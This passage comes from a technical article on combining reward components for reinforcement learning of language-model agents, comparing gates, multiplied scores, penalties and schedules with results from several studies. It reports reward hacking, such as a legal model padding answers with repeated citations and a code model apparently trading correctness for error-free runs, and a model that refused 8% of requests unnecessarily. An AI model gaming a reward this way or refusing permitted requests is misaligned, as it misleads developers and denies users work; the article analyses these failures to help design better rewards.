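|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | – | 55.4% | 85.6% | 68.0% | 54.2% |
| For any short answer | 1.0 | 53.1% | 0.2% | 68.8% | 0.2% |
| For any short answer | 0.75 | 54.4% | 1.5% | 68.7% | 0.5% |
| For any short answer | 0.5 | 53.8% | 0.8% | 68.6% | 0.5% |
| For any short answer | 0.25 | 54.7% | 3.9% | 69.3% | 1.6% |
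| Only if correct | 1.0 | 57.7% | 12.3% | 70.4% | 4.9% |
| Only if correct | 0.25 | 57.7% | 32.8% | 71.2% | 13.8% |

Without the gate, cutting the weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed almost nothing. With the gate, lowering the weight clearly relaxed the length limit. At full weight, the gate raised average accuracy by 1.6 points but also produced more long answers. The gain on AIME looks larger, but that test has only 30 problems. With ordinary GRPO, the gate at full weight left average accuracy at 68.3%, and accuracy rose to 70.6% only when the weight was also cut to 0.25.

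Part of the explanation is that weights cancel out in some groups. When every answer in a group is wrong, only the length reward varies, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels its weight. GDPO avoids this by applying the weight after normalising, but such a group still has no correctness signal to offset the pressure for short answers. With the gate, every wrong answer earns 0, so the group has no effect on length.

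The same researchers trained a programming model with a gated length reward, then added an ungated reward for code that runs without errors. With GDPO, the share of programs that produced errors fell on all four test sets, on one from 13.2% to 2.5%. But the share of hidden tests passed also fell on all four, by 0.2 to 3.3 points. Code can run without errors and still do the wrong thing, so the model may have learned to avoid errors at the expense of correctness.

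### When a gate hides the signal

A gate works only if the policy sometimes passes it. At a 1% pass rate, most groups of eight samples contain no passes. At 10%, 57% of groups contain at least one, and at 25%, 90% do.

Engineers at Amazon describe a run in which a gate stopped training. They wanted the company's Nova Lite 2.0 model to ask about vague programming requests before writing code. A user simulator had the full specification and revealed details only when the model asked. The first version of the reward favored short conversations and gave a bonus for asking only if the final code passed hidden tests. Almost no code passed, so the model almost never received the bonus. It learned to guess in its first turn, and its attempts became so alike that the advantages fell to zero.

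The engineers then removed the gate and penalized guessing:

R = tests passed + 0.6 × asked − 0.4 × guessed − 0.1 × repeated itself

The first term is the share of hidden tests that the code passes. "Asked" is 1 for a question in the first turn and 0.6 for a later one. The model gets this credit only if it eventually writes some code, because otherwise it could ask questions forever. With this reward, the share of attempts with a clarifying question rose from about 34% to 96%.

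However, the code barely improved. Because the testing program never ran the model's code, it gave every attempt the same score, and the component with the largest weight had no influence. This fault may also explain the first failure. The engineers blame difficult tasks for the low pass rate, but if the first version used the same testing program, no code could have passed.

Gating works better for rewarding short answers than for rewarding questions. A short answer is useful only if it is correct, so it makes sense to reward brevity only when the answer is correct. Asking a question is a step toward the right answer, and a model that can't yet produce that answer needs some reward for asking. Developers should therefore gate rewards for extras on achieving the main goal, but reward the steps toward that goal even when the model doesn't reach it. MedAgent-R1 used a gate that made credit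 for a correct answer depend on faithful claims, but imitation had already made most claims faithful before the gate was applied.

### A product of scores for financial advisers

Multiplying scores has a similar effect to a gate, because a zero in one factor cancels the others. Liu (2026), in *ToolRLA*, describes an assistant for financial advisers that calls about 20 functions and must not guarantee returns or recommend individual stocks. Its reward is

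R = format + name × coverage × accuracy + efficiency + compliance

- Format is 1 if the output parses, contains reasoning and has the right field and function names, and 0 otherwise.
- Name is 0 if the agent calls a function that doesn't exist, and 1 otherwise. Coverage is the share of the required functions that it calls, and accuracy measures whether the field values are right.
- Efficiency is max(0, 1 − (steps taken − fewest steps needed) / fewest steps needed).
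- Compliance is −10 if the agent breaks a rule, and 0 otherwise.

The paper calls format a gate and says an output that fails it cannot receive positive reinforcement, but the formula adds the format score to the other scores. An output that lacks the reasoning but is otherwise perfect earns 2 points out of 3, and has a positive advantage if the rest of its group does worse. A real gate would multiply the other scores by the format score.

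Efficiency needs a gate even more. Suppose the kettle task takes at least two calls, an order lookup and a refund. An agent that writes a valid reply without calling any tools earns 1 for format and 0 for correctness. Under the formula it would also earn 2 for efficiency, for a total of 3, the same as a perfect attempt. The paper caps efficiency at 1, but the agent would still earn 2 points.

The product also misses some wrong functions. `issue_store_credit` exists, so calling it instead of `issue_refund` leaves the name score at 1. Coverage falls only to a half because the agent did look up the order, and if all the field values are right, the total is 2.5. MATCH's gate is stricter here because it gives no credit for fields unless the function is right.

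### What the product and the penalty contributed

Liu trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and tested it on 500 queries from advisers.

| Training | Tasks completed | Tool errors | Rule violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 68% | 38% | 10.5% |
| All-or-nothing reward | 82% | 21% | 6.5% |
| Four parts, correctness scores added | 80% | 22% | 6.2% |
| Four parts, correctness scores multiplied | 88% | 15% | – |
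| Multiplied, then preference training | 91% | 14% | 0.8% |

The additive reward completed about ten fewer tasks than the all-or-nothing reward. That difference could be chance, but it doesn't support the paper's argument that all-or-nothing rewards are too coarse. Multiplying the scores instead of adding them led to 40 more completed tasks. On this evidence, splitting correctness into parts helped only when a failure in one part could cancel the credit for the others.

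Removing the efficiency score lowered completion from 88% to 85%, and removing the compliance penalty lowered it to 87%. The paper says violations rose without the penalty but gives no figure. The table suggests the penalty did little by itself, because the additive version included it and still broke rules almost as often as the all-or-nothing version.

Most of the fall in violations came in the last stage, direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Compliance officers supplied 2,038 pairs. Before this stage, the model's output for an adviser included the claim that a client who had withdrawn $500,000 "may be losing confidence in the market". The penalty's checker accepted this unsupported remark because it contained no guarantee or stock recommendation. A penalty can deter only the violations that its checker detects. The first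 round of DPO also made the model refuse 8% of requests unnecessarily. Adding examples and changing a setting reduced this to 1.5%.

The company then gave the assistant to more than 80 advisers. Over three months, the share of queries advisers had to retry manually fell from 28% to 9%, abandoned queries fell from 35% to 14%, and satisfaction rose from 3.1 to 4.3 out of 5. Consultations took 7 minutes instead of 12. The paper also reports that completion rose from 62% to 91% and violations fell from 12% to 0.8%, but these figures match its results on the 500 test queries.

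A before-and-after comparison can't show how much of this came from the reward. The company also replaced a chain of separate models with a single agent, gave it new functions that combined several calls, and retrained it every two or three weeks on its failures. No advisers kept the old system as a control group, so changes in their questions or in the market could have affected the figures too. The paper attributes the rise from 88% to 91% to preference training in one place and to the regular retraining in another.

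### How a large penalty hides other differences

With the penalty of 10, an attempt that breaks a rule always scores below one that doesn't, because the other components add up to at most 3. A penalty of 5 would also guarantee this, but Liu found 5 insufficient and saw no further gain from 20.

A large penalty also affects the rollouts that obeyed the rules. Suppose seven rollouts score 3, 3, 3, 2, 2, 2 and 2. Their standard deviation is 0.49, so a difference of 1 in reward becomes a difference of 2.0 in advantage. Suppose an eighth rollout would have scored 3 but breaks a rule.

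| Penalty | Advantage of the 3s | Advantage of the 2s | Gap | Advantage of the violator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No violator in the group | +1.15 | −0.87 | 2.02 | – |
| 5 | +0.73 | +0.08 | 0.65 | −2.52 |
| 10 | +0.56 | +0.24 | 0.32 | −2.62 |
| 20 | +0.47 | +0.31 | 0.16 | −2.64 |

With the penalty of 10, the violator's reward of −7 raises the standard deviation to 3.15, and the gap between good and mediocre rollouts shrinks to 0.32. The mediocre rollouts now have a positive advantage, so training encourages them. Doubling the penalty to 20 hardly changes the violator's advantage but halves the remaining gap. This may be why the larger penalty brought no further gain.

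A simple remedy is to give every violator the same reward, just below the lowest score that a permitted attempt can earn. If the violator in this example gets −1, the advantages are +0.82 for the 3s, 0 for the 2s and −2.45 for the violator. The gap between the 3s and the 2s is 0.82, and the 2s no longer gain from the violation.

Normalising compliance and quality separately, as GDPO would, restores the gap to 2.0, with advantages of +1.38, −0.62 and −1.65 before the batch step. This works less well when violations are common. If four of eight rollouts break the rule and score 3 for quality, while the other four obey it and score 2, the two components cancel at equal weights and every advantage is zero. A penalty of 10 would correctly favour the compliant rollouts in that group. A developer who normalises separately therefore needs to put a clearly larger weight on compliance than on quality.

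One could also calculate the mean and standard deviation from only the rollouts that follow the rules, and give each rollout that breaks them a fixed negative advantage, such as −2. The rollouts that scored 3 or 2 would then keep their original advantages. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and none of the experiments described here tests it.

Constrained training sets a limit on violations instead of choosing a penalty in advance. The penalty becomes an adjustable multiplier λ, which the program updates after each batch:

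new λ = max(0, λ + η × (measured violation rate − limit))

Here η sets how quickly λ changes. If the limit is 0.1%, the measured violation rate is 3% and η is 10, λ rises by 0.29. It keeps rising until the policy meets the limit, and falls when the violation rate is below the limit. Liu, Dong and colleagues note that a method called Safe RLHF similarly adjusts the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness during training.

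Combining this with GRPO causes two problems. If the multiplier is inside the summed reward, raising it soon stops changing the violator's advantage, as the table shows. The multiplier should therefore apply to a separately normalised compliance score. Rare violations are also hard to measure, because at a rate of 0.1%, a batch of 512 rollouts contains about half a violation on average. The company's software should block forbidden payments itself, whatever the policy has learned.

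### Changing the balance during training

A developer can also change the priorities during training. In ToolRL's original reward, the score for correct calls has six times the range of the format score. Qian and colleagues tried reducing the correctness range, changing the priorities suddenly after 30 steps (roughly a quarter of training), and changing them gradually. They also tried adding a reward for longer reasoning, which reached its maximum of 1 at 512 tokens. In another version, the length needed for the maximum rose from 512 to 1,024 tokens during training. The table gives overall accuracy on BFCL in percent.

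| Reward | Ratio of correctness to format | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6:1 | 46.20 | 52.98 | 44.10 |
| Smaller correctness range | 2:1 | 39.47 | 51.76 | 42.47 |
| Sudden change | 2:1, then 12:1 | 38.85 | 50.66 | 41.33 |
| Gradual change | 1:1 rising to 3:1 | 45.71 | 53.81 | 46.85 |
| Original plus length | 6:1 | 33.23 | 48.89 | 44.98 |
| Original plus rising length target | 6:1 | 28.51 | 48.24 | 43.15 |

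Rewarding longer reasoning clearly harmed the smallest model and lowered the 3B Qwen model's accuracy by four to five points. Llama's accuracy changed by about a point in either direction. Tool calling often needs little reasoning, so rewarding length gives the policy an easy way to earn reward without making better calls.

The smaller correctness range lowered accuracy in all three models. Most of the 1.5B model's loss was again in recognising requests that no function fits. The sudden change cut its score on that test from 56.44% to 10.61%, while its accuracy on ordinary calls stayed the same.

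Qian and colleagues conclude that gradual changes are better than abrupt ones. The results fit that conclusion, but the abrupt schedule also ends with a ratio of 12 to 1, while the gradual one never goes above 3 to 1. A fair test would give both the same starting and final ratios. The gradual schedule also has only a small advantage over keeping the reward unchanged. It gained 0.8 points on one model and 2.8 on another, and lost 0.5 on the third.

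*ResT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reweights tokens instead of rewards. Training still encourages or discourages an output according to its advantage, but the token weights determine which parts of the output change most. Format tokens have high weights early in training, which then fall as the weights of field values and reasoning rise. On API-Bank, this schedule beat constant token weights by 3.9 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, 0.8 for a 4-billion one and 4.9 for an 8-billion one.

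Another result makes these gains hard to trust. ResT's reward is also supposed to change during training, according to the formula

R = β_a × correctness × (1 − progress) + β_f × format × (1 − progress)

Both terms shrink by the same factor, which GRPO cancels when it divides by the standard deviation. Removing the factor should therefore make almost no difference, but it lowered accuracy by 0.8, 4.5 and 6.5 points. Either the code differs from the formula, or results vary this much between runs. If results do vary that much, chance could also explain the gains from the schedule.

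### Switching rewards on and off

A fixed schedule requires the developer to guess when a reward will stop being useful. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* instead uses performance on a separate development set to judge this. A primary reward for correct legal answers stays on throughout, while six auxiliary rewards are used in turn. These cover the markers, the JSON schema, citation format, style, whether the cited statutes exist, and whether those statutes support the conclusion.

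The program tests the model every 100 steps. After an auxiliary reward has been on for at least four tests, the program turns it off if the best score has risen by less than 0.0005 over the last four. It then restores the best version of the model from that period and turns on the next reward. Once all six auxiliary rewards have been used, training continues with the primary reward alone.

The researchers tested this on an 8-billion-parameter model already trained on recorded examples. The scores below are for Chinese court judgments, on a scale from 0 to 1.

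| Reinforcement learning | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7667 |
| Primary reward only | 0.7684 |
| All seven rewards throughout | 0.7671 |
| Auxiliary rewards in turn, without restoring | 0.7718 |
| Auxiliary rewards in turn, with restoring | 0.7786 |

Using all the rewards at once was no better than using the primary reward alone. Alternating between them added 0.0034 to the score, and restoring the best earlier version of the model added another 0.0068. Two thirds of the gain came from restoring earlier versions, which a developer could also do with a single reward. In separate runs without the imitation stage, changing the order of the auxiliary rewards moved the score by up to 0.0064, so the benefit of alternating is uncertain. The method can also require up to 80% more training steps, because the program discards and repeats some of them.

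The study offers better evidence that an auxiliary reward can become harmful if it stays on. The reward for citing real statutes is the share of an answer's citations that exist. An answer with two real citations and one invented one scores 0.67, and adding nine repeats of the real citations raises the score to 0.92.

| Training | Citation reward | Accuracy in applying statutes | Citations per answer |
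|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.542 | 0.667 | 3.18 |
| Citation reward always on | 0.934 | 0.669 | 12.46 |
| Citation reward retired when progress stopped | 0.761 | 0.681 | 4.27 |

Retiring the reward limited the padding but didn't fix the flaw that caused it. Counting each statute only once would remove the incentive to repeat real ones, and a developer should make that change before trying a schedule.

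### A complete reward for the kettle agent

Suppose again that the customer in the vague version of the kettle task wants another kettle by the weekend. The hidden goal gives store credit a value of 1, a refund 0.3 and no payment 0. A reward for this task could be

R = −1 if the agent makes a forbidden payment or opens a forbidden record

R = G + 0.2 × G × C × (1 − U) − 0.3 U − 0.1 E − 0.05 q otherwise

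| Term | Meaning | Scored by |
|---|---|---|
| G | Value of the final records for this customer | Program |
| C | Clarity of the message, from 0 to 1 | Judging model |
| U | 1 if the documents or records fail to support any claim, otherwise 0 | Program and entailment model |
| E | 1 if any call breaks its schema, otherwise 0 | Program |
| q | Number of questions, counted up to five | Program |

The reward deducts points for invalid calls and unsupported claims but adds none for valid calls and supported claims. An agent that does nothing scores 0, and one that promises a payment without making it scores −0.3. The judging model's clarity score counts only if the agent has made a useful payment and sent a supported message, and it can change the reward by at most 0.2. No permitted attempt can score below −0.65, so violations always score lowest.

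The four rollouts below all have clear messages, so C is 1 for each. The plain sum gives one point each for valid calls, the right payment, a supported message and a clear message. The last column excludes the violating rollout from the mean and standard deviation.

| Rollout | Plain sum | Reward R | GRPO advantage | Advantage without the violator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks, issues store credit, explains it correctly | 4 | 1.15 | +1.11 | +1.27 |
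| Asks, issues store credit, promises delivery by Saturday | 3 | 0.65 | +0.48 | −0.10 |
| Doesn't ask, issues a refund after one invalid call | 2 | 0.26 | −0.01 | −1.17 |
| Asks, then issues both a refund and store credit | 3 | −1.00 | −1.59 | −2 (fixed) |

The plain sum gives the double payment the same score as store credit with an unsupported promise, and a higher score than the unwanted refund. The new reward ranks the four rollouts sensibly. But with ordinary GRPO, the violating rollout lowers the mean reward so much that training encourages the unsupported promise. Leaving that rollout out corrects this, but only slightly.

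The numbers in the formula reflect priorities, so each company should choose its own. For example, the penalty of 0.05 per question is small enough that asking scores higher than guessing. Suppose, as before, that 60% of customers who send the vague message want a refund and 40% want store credit, and that the wrong choice always scores 0.3. Issuing a refund without asking then scores 0.72 on average, before clarity is counted, while asking once scores 0.95.

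Asking a question does not by itself increase the reward. If the untrained policy almost never generates questions, the developer could begin with examples for it to imitate, or add a small bonus for useful questions and remove it once the policy generates them reliably.

### Finding components that dominate or do nothing

Before training, the developer should run each scoring program on a few handwritten rollouts with known results. In the Amazon run, a correct program would have failed every test, exposing the fault at once. Scorers can also break later. At the company that used ToolRLA, the accuracy score was zero for two days after someone renamed a field in the software. Because the reward multiplies its correctness scores, the zero removed all credit for correct calls.

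During training, the developer should log each component separately, with its mean and its standard deviation within groups, because the average reward can hide a component that no longer varies. If the reward has gates, the developer should also log how often each one opens. A component that doesn't vary isn't always broken, since a rule that the agent always obeys also produces identical scores. Amazon recommends reading rollouts sorted by the suspect component's score instead of the total, which makes it easier to tell whether the scorer is working.

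Training again without one component shows what it contributes, provided the developer measures what the component was meant to change. Removing ToolRLA's compliance penalty hardly changed task completion, but the penalty was meant to reduce violations. Each such test needs a full training run. Developers can use less compute by recalculating the advantages of saved rollouts without the component. In the kettle group, removing the schema deduction of 0.1 changes the refund's GRPO advantage from −0.01 to +0.09, so training would encourage a refund the customer didn't want.

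These checks don't show whether the agent is doing its job better, because they all use the training reward. In ToolRL's experiments, models that imitated examples before reinforcement learning earned higher training rewards than models that didn't, but did worse on the benchmarks. The legal model's citation reward rose by 0.39 while its accuracy in applying statutes rose by 0.002. For the kettle agent, the final test should use a different user simulator and a different judging model, and people should read some of the conversations.
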